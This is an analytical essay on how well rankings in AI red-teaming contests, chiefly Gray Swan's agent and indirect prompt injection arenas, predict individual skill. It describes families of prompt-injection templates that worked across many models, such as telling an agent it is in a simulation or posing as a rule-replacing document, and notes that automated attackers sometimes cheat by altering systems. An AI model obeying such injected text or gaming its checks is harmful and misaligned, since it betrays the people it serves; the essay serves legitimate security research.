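On the platform Kaggle, contestants build programs that make predictions, such as which customers will leave a company, and submit the predictions for scoring. During the contest, Kaggle calculates a public leaderboard from part of the test data and keeps the rest for the final ranking. Comparing a contestant's public and final scores shows how much of the early score came from fitting the part of the data used for the public leaderboard.

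The danger comes from repeated submissions. If someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best set will typically get about 55% right, but random guessing will still average 50% on new questions. People honestly trying to improve a program can be misled in the same way if they keep every change that happens to raise their public score.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) says Kaggle's main defences are limiting how often people can submit and rounding the scores. It proposes a leaderboard that updates a contestant's score only when a new entry beats their previous best by a clear margin, so that contestants learn nothing from small accidental gains. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) shows that contestants can still exploit this leaderboard when the public test set is small, and proposes releasing an estimate based on a random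 resample of the data instead of the exact score.

In practice, the problem seems to be smaller than the theory suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final results in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, which is encouraging for contests that give constant feedback. However, ranks can change even when scores hold up. If the top 20 entries differ by a tenth of a percentage point, very small changes will reorder them, which matters to a recruiter who invites the top ten. In the reviews published with the paper (NeurIPS, 2019), one referee asked the researchers to report whether the ranking of submissions also stayed the same.

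A good final score on Kaggle's hidden data shows that a program works on new cases from the same source, but its author might still do badly in the next competition.

The equivalent for red teaming would be to rerun each winning attack on the same model, ideally several times and with a different judge, and then on slightly altered behaviours that contestants never saw. The organiser would need complete transcripts, continued access to the exact models used, and altered behaviours of similar difficulty. Red-teaming contests may inflate scores more than Kaggle does, because they often allow unlimited attempts and count any success. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, but a single rerun will almost always fail. To learn whether contestants could find other attacks, the organiser would have to test the same people on new targets.

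### Trials, rivals and changing conditions

How much results persist depends more on how many chances people have to show their skill than on which game they play. Potter van Loon and colleagues found in simulations that skill outweighs chance in online poker after about 1,500 hands, but 59% of the players in their data had played fewer than 100. Discover Magazine describes an experiment that controlled the quality of each player's cards. Experts lost less than novices with bad cards but won less with good ones, and on average they finished with no more money. The researchers concluded that chance dominates poker. Both results can be correct because they describe different lengths of play. Getty and colleagues similarly suggest that professional basketball results are more predictable than hockey results because basketball teams have many more chances to score.

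Luck also accounts for more of the results when contestants are closely matched. In Lambrecht's data, the players who paid $60 to enter differed slightly less in skill than those who paid $3.50, perhaps because weaker players avoid high stakes. In the skill-plus-luck model, halving the spread of skill among entrants cuts its variance to a quarter, which lowers a reliability of 0.5 to 0.2. The contest then needs four times as many trials to return to 0.5. An open red-teaming contest ranks beginners and professionals together, so its results should be more persistent than results from high-stakes poker would suggest, though much of that persistence would come from the difference in skill between beginners and professionals.

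Scoring rules can add or remove chances to use skill. Getty and colleagues point out that if a fantasy-sports company priced every athlete exactly in line with expected performance, every team that spent the full budget would be an equally good choice, and luck would decide the winner. If a red-teaming contest awarded points in exact proportion to difficulty, knowing which targets are easy would no longer be an advantage, but being able to break the hard ones still would. Recruiters probably want to measure that ability.

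In most of these studies, the task also stayed the same. A poker hand in September has the same rules as one in March, and Kaggle's hidden cases resemble its public ones. Investing is different, because success can change the conditions that produced it. Fama and French discuss a model by Berk and Green in which investors pour money into a skilled manager's fund until it becomes too large to keep beating the market. Their data contradict most of the model's predictions, so it probably doesn't explain why few funds stay ahead. But red teaming has a more direct version of this effect, because each successful attack helps developers block it. Persistence figures from poker or fantasy sports may therefore be too high for a red teamer who relies on a few favourite attacks, even if the number of trials and the range of ability are similar.

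### Hacking contests and security jobs

Bug bounties and capture-the-flag contests resemble red teaming more than poker does. None of the studies described so far covers either, but the contests' rules affect how a recruiter should interpret a long run of success.

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to report security flaws, usually rewarding only the first person to report each one. Hunters choose their own targets and hours. Someone who leads the annual rankings three years in a row may be exceptionally skilled, but may also work full-time while rivals hunt at weekends, or own a scanning tool that finds the same flaw on hundreds of websites. A fairer test would compare hunters' valid reports per hour at a company that had just opened its first programme, so that nobody had a head start. Platforms would need to record hours worked and duplicate reports, because a hunter who finds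 a flaw an hour after someone else has shown the same skill but earns nothing.

Capture-the-flag contests control more of these conditions. Everyone works on the same security puzzles for the same period, often a weekend, and new puzzles make old answers less useful. An organiser could easily fit ratings to the results by treating each puzzle as an opponent. The main difficulty is that many of these contests rank teams. A team can stay at the top for years while its members change, because good players want to join it. As with the superforecasters' elite teams, its record then reflects recruitment and teamwork as well as individual ability.

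Testing whether contest rank predicts performance in a security job is harder than testing persistence, because employers see the work only of people they hire. Suppose that contest scores and job performance are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 across all entrants, which would make the contest a very useful guide. If a company hires only from the top 2%, the correlation among its recruits will be about 0.19, because their contest scores are so similar. The company would need more than 200 recruits for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Gray Swan had hired far too few people from the Arena by June 2025 to do this. A manager who noticed that the highest-ranked recruits were no better than the others might wrongly conclude that the contest was useless. If the company instead gave the same paid trial to a random sample of all entrants, about 30 people would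 be enough.

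## What red-teaming contest records show about individuals

Some organisers of red-teaming contests have published results for individuals, in several cases by name. These records are direct evidence about red teamers, whereas results from poker players and forecasters are only suggestive. The records' main weakness is that they cover only people who placed near the top.

### Where the breaks come from

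A small minority made most of the breaks in the 2025 agent challenge. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* lists the final top 100 out of almost 2,000 participants. Their scores total about 45,800, or 74% of the contest's 62,000 breaks if both figures count breaks the same way. The top 50 alone made half. People in the top 100 averaged 458 breaks each, compared with about nine for everyone else.

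Breaks were even more concentrated in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a later three-week contest with 464 participants and 8,648 breaks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that the top 50 users accounted for about 88% of the breaks, and interprets this as a sign that a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. But those users also made about 88% of the attempts.

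If the same 50 people led in both attempts and breaks, they averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 breaks each, while the other 414 participants averaged 80 attempts and 2.5 breaks. The leaders would have made 60 times as many attempts but succeeded at the same rate, about 3.2%. If the top 50 by attempts and the top 50 by breaks were partly different people, the top 50 by breaks had a success rate above 3.2%. Success rates can also understate skill, because the most skilled people may spend more of their time on the hardest models. In this contest, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against the weakest model and 0.5% against the strongest.

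A third explanation for a high total is that someone reused one idea many times. The same paper reports five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked on several behaviours and models, and four of these groups each came from a single person. The largest group contained 63 successful attacks, covering 21 of the 41 behaviours and nine models. The champion of Gray Swan's 2025 contest for image-based attacks told Croft, in *Picture Perfect Jailbreaks*, that one template with small adjustments had met every goal.

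The public leaderboards don't include people's attempts, so they can't show how much of this concentration comes from skill, long hours or reusable templates.

### Ties at the top

The five people who tied for first in the agent challenge probably ran out of things to break. Each had 924 breaks, enough to cover every behaviour on 21 of the 22 models. Gray Swan added two of the 22 towards the end.

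Gray Swan doesn't state a maximum score, so this one is inferred, but other figures support it. Two people tied for the best score in the first wave, with 180, four in the second, also with 180, and five in the third, with 220. These scores are all multiples of 20, the number of models excluding the two late additions. Gray Swan also kept a live leaderboard running after the contest closed, and although one person added 290 breaks there, nobody passed 924.

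A ceiling on scores hides differences between the best people. One of the five might have been able to break twice as many behaviours as another if the contest had offered more. The ceiling also compressed the top of the early rankings, where the first wave's top ten all scored between 169 and 180.

The problem was worse in a ten-day event that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 solved at least one of the event's 11 challenges. Those 217 people solved a median of ten challenges. A third of them, 72 people, solved all 11, and another 52 solved ten.

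Such a contest can separate beginners from competent people, but it can't identify the best ten. Suppose one person has a 99% chance of solving each challenge and another has a 90% chance. The first person gets a perfect score 90% of the time and the second 31%, so a perfect score is weak evidence of being the better of the two. Nearly all the information about the leaders came from the final challenge, which 170 players tried and 74 solved, while 213 solved the first challenge.

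Breaking ties by speed may not help. In the same event, the median player solved their first challenge 13.6 hours after the contest opened, but only 19 minutes after first starting a challenge. Speed measured from the opening would therefore have depended mostly on when people started playing. Organisers who want to use speed could time each person from when they first open a challenge.

Targets that nobody can break separate contestants no better than targets that everyone can break. *Gray Swan AI*, a contestant's account of the first Arena contest in 2024, describes three models that nobody broke in the original 24 hours. The company then extended the contest to a month. The contestant finished 31st with 1,900 points, despite connection problems, while the leaders had about 2,300.

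Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes bonus points for levels that few teams solved, which is one way to separate the leaders. But the contest ranked its 224 teams, not the 621 people in them, so its results don't show what any one person contributed.

### How one contestant won at DEF CON

A leaderboard doesn't show why someone won, but the grand-prize winner of a 2024 contest explained their win in a post for CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. The hacking conference DEF CON held the contest to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Judges assessed written reports, paid bounties for good ones and gave the grand prize for the best single submission.

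The winner began with an ordinary jailbreak, which earned a bounty. On the second day, the organisers added a higher tier for more substantial flaws. The winner didn't understand what would qualify until a conversation with an organiser, and then realised that the target was the model card, a document that describes what a model can do and how often it refuses harmful requests. The winner looked for uses that the card didn't warn about, and found that the model would readily summarise laws that don't exist. A judge replied that the report was close to a top bounty but needed 20 prompts instead of eight, so the winner wrote 12 more.

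The winner thought understanding what counted as a flaw mattered most, but also credited a general knowledge of what language models get wrong and a sense of which mistakes would hurt people. An employer would value all three, because real red teaming includes looking for failures that nobody has specified. A count of breaks would mostly miss these skills.

However, advice from an organiser and a judge also helped decide the result, and contestants who didn't ask may not have received the same help. The account comes from the winner, and it can't show how many others had the same insight and lost.

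### From one wave to the next

The weekly rankings in the agent challenge show that most early leaders also did well on behaviours they hadn't seen before. Seven of the top ten in wave 1 were in the top ten again in wave 2, and the other three came 12th, 14th and 16th. Eight of the ten were in wave 3's top ten.

The table shows how many breaks the top 40 from wave 1 added between the end of that week and the end of the contest. Most of these later breaks were on new behaviours, but some were on wave 1's.

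| Rank in wave 1 | Breaks in wave 1 | Average breaks added later |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 169–180 | 666 |
| 11–20 | 152–168 | 409 |
| 21–30 | 134–151 | 297 |
| 31–40 | 124–133 | About 310 |

The correlation between first-week score and later breaks is about 0.57 among these 40 people. It would probably be higher across the whole field, because these people all had similar first-week scores. The top ten after the first week were clearly stronger as a group, but below 20th place, early rank did not predict later breaks.

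The person in 11th place made 168 breaks in the first week and only six in the next three weeks. Five others in the top 40 added fewer than 75 each. Even someone who had only been lucky in the first week would have found more by continuing to play, so these six had probably almost stopped. Without them, the correlation rises to about 0.67. Part of the apparent decline in performance therefore came from people losing interest or having less free time.

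A strong result in one wave could also mislead. The person who came fifth in wave 2, with 178 breaks, was outside the top 40 in wave 1 and the top 60 in wave 3, and finished the contest with 266 breaks in total.

Of wave 1's top 40, 26 were also in wave 2's top 40. This overlap is more impressive the more people were seriously competing. For fields of different sizes, the table shows how many repeats chance alone would produce, and what correlation between the waves would produce 26 if scores follow a normal distribution.

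| People competing in both waves | Repeats expected by chance | Correlation that would produce 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.6 |

Most participants made very few breaks, so the lower rows are more realistic. Even with only 100 serious contestants, chance would put just one of wave 1's top ten in the next wave's top ten, but seven were there. Luck can't explain that overlap, though free time and reusable attacks might, because the waves were only a week apart and most of the models stayed the same.

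Contestants' first-break wins were much less stable across waves than their total breaks. Clovis Mint and P1njec70r won 23 of the 64 first-break bounties for the first three waves and none of the 22 for the fourth. zardav and Bob1 won five of the first 64 and then 12 of the last 22. All four finished in the top six by total breaks, with at least 910 each, so Clovis Mint and P1njec70r still broke almost everything in wave 4.

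### From one contest to the next

Gray Swan's other leaderboards provide a harder test, because the tasks and some of the models were different. The Arena's general rules allow each person only one account, so usernames can be used to track people across contests. Some people change their usernames, though, and one appears as both Bob and Bob1 on the same page, so counts of repeat appearances may be slightly too low.

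Gray Swan's *Harmful AI Assistant Leaderboard* covers a contest, held shortly before the agent challenge, in which people tried to make AI assistants help with harmful tasks. Of its 20 top scorers, 11 reached the agent challenge's top 100. If all 20 had entered the agent challenge and its results had been random, only one would be expected to reach the top 100.

But only two of the 20 reached the top ten, and they had finished eighth and 19th in the earlier contest. The four who had tied for first came 16th, 23rd, 25th and outside the top 100. Results in the earlier contest were a good guide to who would do well again, but not to who would lead. The winner of the agent challenge, zardav, was not among the 20, although a separate prize list shows zardav was the ninth-fastest to break all five models.

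A contest held a month after the agent challenge asked people to make models plan harm in their written reasoning. Croft explains in *Inside the Dangerous Reasoning Challenge* that a break had to work on several test cases, so one lucky response was not enough. On Gray Swan's *Dangerous Reasoning Leaderboard*, 19 of the top 20 had been in the agent challenge's top 100, compared with 13 of the next 30. The table shows how the agent challenge's top 100 did afterward.

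| Final rank in the agent challenge | People | Later in the top 20 | Later in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 4 (40%) |
| 11–50 | 40 | 9 (23%) | 14 (35%) |
| 51–100 | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) |

Reaching the top 100 of the first contest strongly predicted success in the second, but rank within the top 100 mattered less. The people who came second and fifth in the second contest had been 43rd and 69th in the first. Ten people picked at random from the top 100 would have matched the top ten's 40% about 9% of the time.

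These percentages also reflect both whether people entered and how well they did. Six of the agent challenge's top ten are missing from the later top 50. It took only 23 breaks to come 50th, while the leaders had 152, so most of the six probably didn't enter or hardly tried.

At least one strong contestant may have left because of a job. Clovis Mint, who came first in each of the three weekly rankings and fourth overall, became a red-team engineer at Gray Swan, according to Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*. Croft reports that the company has hired or contracted more than fourteen Arena winners. In fantasy sports, the people who leave tend to be those who have been losing. A red-teaming contest that is also used for recruitment loses some of its best people too, so comparing only those who remain may understate how well early success predicts later skill.

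Prize money gives a rough picture of who did well in other contests. Gray Swan's list of total Arena winnings from about October 2025 shows $9,483 for Clovis Mint and $6,448 for P1njec70r. They won all but $221 and $12 of this, respectively, in the agent challenge. Wyatt Walls, who came second in that contest, had won almost $5,000 elsewhere. The second-highest earner on the list, with $10,665, finished 36th in the agent challenge and won about $2,000 there. This person had been eighth in its first wave, so the first week's ranking was a better guide to their wider success than the final one.

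There is less evidence about people who move between organisers. The champion of the image contest had placed eighth in Microsoft's prompt-injection contest but came only 55th in the agent challenge. The champion ranked 23rd in the agent challenge's first wave, then disappeared from its weekly rankings. The image contest began on 19 March 2025, during the agent challenge's second week, so competing in both at once may explain the low finish better than a lack of skill at attacking agents. Also, someone chosen as an example because they won one contest is more likely than most to have done well in others.

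### The missing figures

The contest that Gray Swan launched in October 2026 could provide the best test so far. The models and technical demands had changed in the roughly 18 months since the agent challenge. Kahn reported on opening day that the contest would release new scenarios every week until 2 November. No named ranking seems to be public yet.

Even a ranking that named contestants would omit most of what an analyst needs. The most important omission is a full list of entrants, without which nobody can tell people who failed from people who didn't enter. The ranking would also omit the number of attempts and hours behind each score, and who stopped competing because they had taken paid work. Bozdemir and colleagues had detailed logs for their event, but they anonymised the participants, so outsiders can't link those results to other contests.

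Gray Swan must already have much of this information, since its researchers plotted attempts and breaks by participant for the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Its weekly Proving Ground could add dozens of short rounds per person. But Gray Swan says the global ranking there adds ten points for every break and lets latecomers complete old challenges, so it rewards time spent. To measure whether the same people do well week after week, the company would have to save a separate ranking at the end of each week, before latecomers could change it.

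## Whether success comes from general skill or a reusable trick

Many contestants who lead an early round do well again later. They may be working out how to attack each new target, or they may be reusing an attack that already works. The attacks provide some evidence of which it is, because researchers can rerun them without the people who wrote them.

### Rerunning winning attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes an experiment of this kind, using attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena of late 2025. For each combination of model and behaviour, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on each of 15 models, the contest's 13 and two others. Four of the 15 can't process images, so they received only the 2,449 attacks that don't need images.

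The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to beat, with 0.5% of attempts against it succeeding in the contest.

| Model the attacks had originally beaten | Attacks | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% | At least 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% | Over 10% |
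| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | Over 10% on each | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models | About 0% |

The paper's explanation is that only attacks that exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions can get past strong safety training, and that most models share such weaknesses. Simpler attacks work only on models with poor safety training. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same pattern in the 2025 agent challenge and suggested using an attack's success on other models as a rough measure of its strength.

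Differences in the behaviours attacked may explain part of the pattern. In the contest's two main waves, people broke Opus on only 13 of 37 behaviours, and those may have been the easiest on every model. The attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro covered all 37. A fairer comparison would use only the 13 shared behaviours. Contestants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others, so some attacks may already have been adjusted several times before the researchers reran them.

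Even so, a break on Opus is probably better evidence of a strong attack than a break on Qwen. The 2025 agent challenge gave one point for either, so a person's total doesn't show whether their breaks were on the hardest models or on easy ones.

The researchers also reran the attacks on the models they had originally beaten, and many failed. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, and the rate was similar on several weaker models. The contest's design helps explain the failures, because contestants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to request a verdict. They requested one after about a quarter of their 271,588 attempts. A contestant could therefore repeat the same prompt until it happened to work and submit only that reply, while a rerun produced just one reply.

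A repeat rate of 50% could mean that every attack works half the time, or that half of them always work and the rest hardly ever do. A second rerun would show which is true, because 25% of attacks would work in both reruns in the first case and 50% in the second. The researchers reran each attack only once per model, and acknowledge that this makes the results less reliable.

A single accepted break is therefore partly luck. Much of that luck averages out over hundreds of breaks, but differences in how people play remain. If one contestant has 100 breaks that would each work again 90% of the time and another has 100 that would each work again 10% of the time, the first contestant's breaks are far more reliable, but the leaderboard shows a tie.

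### One template, many breaks

The same paper searched for attacks that work widely with very little change. The researchers converted each successful attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then linked any two with a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. They kept the five groups that covered at least three behaviours.

| General idea of the template | Attacks | Behaviours | Models | People who contributed |
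|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the agent is inside a simulation | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Poses as a formal document that replaces the rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Uses visual formatting to present overriding rules | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Invents ethical "modes" for the agent | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Starts with harmless content, then adds commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The nine people who contributed to the last family may have reached similar wording separately, from techniques that were already well known.

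Together the families contain 117 attacks, less than 5% of those in the rerun experiment, so close copying accounts for a small part of the contest's successes. It could still matter a lot for one person's rank, since the largest family has 63 attacks and the contest's top 50 averaged about 150 breaks each. The method also misses looser reuse, where someone keeps the idea but rewrites the text. Total breaks on two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply around the time that contestants discovered widely applicable templates.

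There is a good case for counting all 63 breaks as skill. One person found a weakness that nine models shared, and 463 other people had the same opportunity. A developer may learn more from that than from 63 unrelated quirks, because one repair could prevent many breaks. A professional should also be able to recognise that an attack will generalise and to adapt it quickly. Concentrating on a single technique can even work better than trying many. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an automated attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could search freely, but in only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one technique.

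The argument against counting the later breaks as further evidence of skill is that, like other attempts that share an idea, they mostly confirm one discovery, while a recruiter wants to know whether the person will make another. Four of the 464 contestants, or just under 1%, each single-handedly produced one of the four widest families. If that was pure luck, the chance that at least one of the four would do it again in a similar contest is about 3%. If skill makes them 20 times as likely to succeed as the average contestant, the chance is 53%. A repeat by any of them would be strong evidence of skill, but with only four people, the lack of a repeat would be weak evidence against it.

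Counting repeated successes can also mislead the sponsor. Zorz describes an experiment in which two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks chosen as weak spots. In the worst case, an attack succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 against the other copy. A gap of eight tasks could be chance, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups tested. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the tools repeating one trick in new wording. Their paper, *PIPETTE* (2026), presents a system that sorts attacks by technique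 and gives the attacker an extra reward for succeeding with a new one.

One attacker can succeed more often than another while using fewer techniques. In an example Damianakis and Psounis take from a system called ASPIRE, a search that kept refining what already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that kept trying new approaches succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. A leaderboard of successes would have ranked the first search higher. These attackers were programs, and people may get bored of repeating a trick, but the prizes in most contests also give people a reason to keep using one that works.

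### The attack and the attacker

None of these experiments tested whether a person's ability carries over to new targets. When researchers rerun an attack, its author isn't there to notice why it fails and change it. A red teamer might write a different attack for each model, so their ability would carry over even though each attack worked on only one model. Most of the successful attacks in the 2025 challenge were tailored to one model and behaviour. Another contestant might have a template that works on nine models but no idea what to try once developers block it.

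The strategies people used were also a poor guide to success. AI models sorted the late-2025 contest's attempts into 27 strategies, such as impersonating someone in authority or inventing an emergency. Of these, 24 had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. Success rates varied more by target model, from 0.5% to 8.5%. Attempts combined four strategies on average, which blurs the differences between strategies, and a few people who relied on one strategy could have shifted its figure. Still, just knowing about a good trick seems to give a contestant little advantage. Choosing the right target and writing the attack well probably matter more, and both could be lasting skills.

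OpenAI has tested whether an AI attacker's ability transfers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to attack other models and rewarded whenever it caused a genuine failure. It remained effective with scenarios, goals and target models that were absent from its training. The researchers trained it against many different defenders so that it wouldn't just learn the quirks of one. When they trained it against a single defender, according to Damianakis and Psounis, it fell back on a narrow class of strategies. By analogy, a contestant's success against many different models should be better evidence of general ability than the same number of breaks on one model, though this is a guess about people based on software.

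Another of their experiments isolated the effect of learning from failure. An AI attacker had the same number of tries against a target in two conditions. In one, the tries were independent, and in the other, the attacker saw each result before trying again. Seeing the results led to more successes, and the advantage grew with the number of tries. Persistence therefore helps an attacker more if they use the feedback. A contest total doesn't show whether a competitor learned from failed attempts or just made many of them, but an organiser with complete logs could check whether a person's attempts improve.

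Someone who depends on a trick will have to replace it fairly soon. In the rerun experiment, attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model, because 344 of the attacks came from contestants who had beaten the older one. But even if all 344 had worked on the older model again, the other attacks would still have succeeded on it about 37% of the time.

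*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that contestants in spring 2025 were already using text that imitates a model's own reasoning, which had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies in the later contest. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, *GPT-Red* (2026), credits an early version of the model with discovering a class of attacks based on the same idea. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model in July 2026. A contestant who built a high score on that idea in 2025 would have needed a different idea by the following summer.

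### From chatbots to agents

The biggest change of target so far has been the move from chatbots to agents, which changed the task as well as the models. A contestant could persuade a chatbot gradually over a long conversation. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the contestant wrote one passage for the agent to read and couldn't reply to what the agent did next. Someone skilled at gradual persuasion could no longer use that skill within an attack, though they could still try again with a new passage.

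Strategies also differed between kinds of agent. The researchers separately listed the three most successful strategies against agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer screen. Only one strategy appeared on more than one list.

Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, thinks fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. The original Arena's community grew to about 15,000 people, counted by participation in its Discord channel. Fredrikson told Kahn that this number hasn't fallen, but that it would have if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep people engaged.

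This is an informed impression from someone who sees all the data, but it doesn't show how particular people's results changed. It also groups contestants who may lack the skills to attack agents with those who may have the skills but find the preparation too tedious to do for a chance at a prize. Recruiters should separate the two groups because people in the second might return for a salary.

The contests don't test all the new technical work either. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the organisers built each environment, marked where the attack would go and told contestants which action to cause. On a private engagement, red teamers may have to do much of this themselves. Someone like the Melbourne lawyer who led the original Arena could therefore do well in a contest about agents and still struggle with the job.

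The technical part may be the easiest to teach. If Fredrikson is right that beginners can learn it without years of experience, an early score against chatbots could still identify people worth training. The redesigned Arena has beginner challenges and training certificates, so Gray Swan could eventually compare people's first scores with their results after training. The closest evidence so far is the overlap between the leaders of the harmful-assistant contest and the agent challenge, but contestants could use conversation in both.

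### When contestants use AI

Contestants can now ask an AI model to suggest attacks, write code or do the entire task. The best evidence on how this changes rankings comes from capture-the-flag contests, so it applies to AI red teaming only by analogy.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 people who entered a 24-hour contest at a university. The contest had 17 new puzzles, and the researchers gave participants an assistant running on Anthropic's models. Before the contest, participants rated their own knowledge of security and said how many security challenges they had solved with AI.

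The highest scorers reported expertise in both security and AI. Of the people who had experience with AI but knew little about security, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Of those who had neither, 85% solved one puzzle or none. So did two of the three people who knew security but had little experience with AI. That last group is too small to prove much, and all the expertise was self-reported, but the results suggest that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge.

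In the chat logs, people with more AI experience used deliberate prompting techniques, such as working through a puzzle in stages, in 66% of cases, compared with 23% for those with less experience. They succeeded at 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for the less experienced. Some of the weakest teams repeatedly pasted in the whole puzzle, hoping for a better answer, which worked about 13% of the time. The best teams told the assistant what they had noticed and what they suspected, so their knowledge of security still helped.

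AI assistance also makes a score depend on the quality of the tool. The researchers ran automated agents on the same puzzles, with no human help beyond the setup. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams, for less than $100. When the researchers replaced its model with an older and smaller one, it scored 1,100. In a contest that lets people bring their own AI, a difference that large could come from one competitor paying for a better model. To compare people, an organiser would have to give everyone the same model and budget.

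*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a much larger event, Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark contest, where 17 of the top 25 teams had an AI agent, as did 16 of the next 75. Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused the high ranks, and good teams may adopt new tools sooner. Either way, a high rank in such a contest is now partly a sign of having a good agent.

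In a separate Hack The Box event in November 2025, teams with AI and teams without it attempted the same 36 challenges. Overall, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it, but among the top 5% the ratio was 1.69. The only team to solve all 36 did not use AI, and the best team with AI solved 32. If AI helps weaker contestants most, it brings scores closer together and makes rankings depend more on luck, as happens among closely matched poker players. The ratio could also have been lower at the top because the human-only field included more casual entrants.

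The best humans have probably lost their lead since then. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the UK AI Security Institute's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for hacking tests.

### Directing automated attackers

Automated attackers already outperform the typical contestant in AI red teaming. OpenAI built a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the human red teamers when it wrote a single attack and did better when it could test its attacks on the target first.

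The 13% figure probably describes a typical human attack rather than what all the contestants achieved together. The rerun experiment included 109 successful human attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine for any behaviour, so people must have broken at least 13 of the contest's 41 behaviours (32%) on that model. Contestants also divided their time among 13 models with hidden names, and the organisers added GPT-5.1 only for the last wave. The best people may have been much closer to GPT-Red than the averages suggest, but the gap is wide enough that developers will want automated attackers to do most of the searching. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and says it will continue to use human red teamers alongside it.

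The human's job then shifts towards choosing what the software should attack, giving it ideas and checking what it finds. A score earned by hand should predict some of these skills. Damianakis and Psounis found that their automated attacker succeeded in fewer attempts when it started from a strong example, though it covered fewer techniques. Starting from a weak example made it worse on both measures. A person who writes unusually good attacks could supply the strong examples. But GPT-5.5 can already write attacks as good as the typical contestant's, so only people well above that level would add much, and a contest with a low maximum score makes those people hard to tell apart.

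Experience breaking models by hand may also help people direct the search after it starts. An experienced red teamer may recognise a failed attack that almost worked, or notice that 500 new attacks are the same one reworded. Tang and colleagues' best teams contributed in a similar way by supplying context that the AI lacked.

A contest tests other parts of the job poorly. Automated attackers sometimes cheat, for example by altering parts of a system that a real attacker couldn't reach, and OpenAI uses programs and AI judges to reject such attacks. In a contest, the organiser does this checking, so scores don't reflect how well contestants could do it. Scores do reflect the patience to rewrite an attack hundreds of times, which matters much less when software does the rewriting.

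A rough calculation shows how much the change could reduce the score's predictive value. Suppose that a contest score has a reliability of 0.5, and that the true correlation between skill at writing attacks and skill at directing automated ones is also 0.5. Both figures are invented. The correlation between the score and skill at directing automated attacks would then be 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35. The top 2% of the leaderboard would average 1.7 standard deviations above the field in writing attacks by hand, but only 0.9 in directing automated ones. They would still be better candidates than people picked at random, but many of the people best at directing automated attacks would rank below the top 2%.

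The correlation between contestants' manual scores and their results with an automated attacker is unknown. The 2025 agent challenge prohibited automation, so its rankings can't show how the same people would have done with one. To estimate the correlation, an organiser would have to give contestants the same tool and budget on new targets, then compare the results with their manual scores.

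## How organisers choose red teamers, and how early rounds could choose better

### Written applications

Some organisers choose red teamers before the applicants have attacked anything. Anthropic did this when it recruited people to test its classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied, and that the model Claude 3 Opus graded their answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, nearly all of them applicants with high grades.

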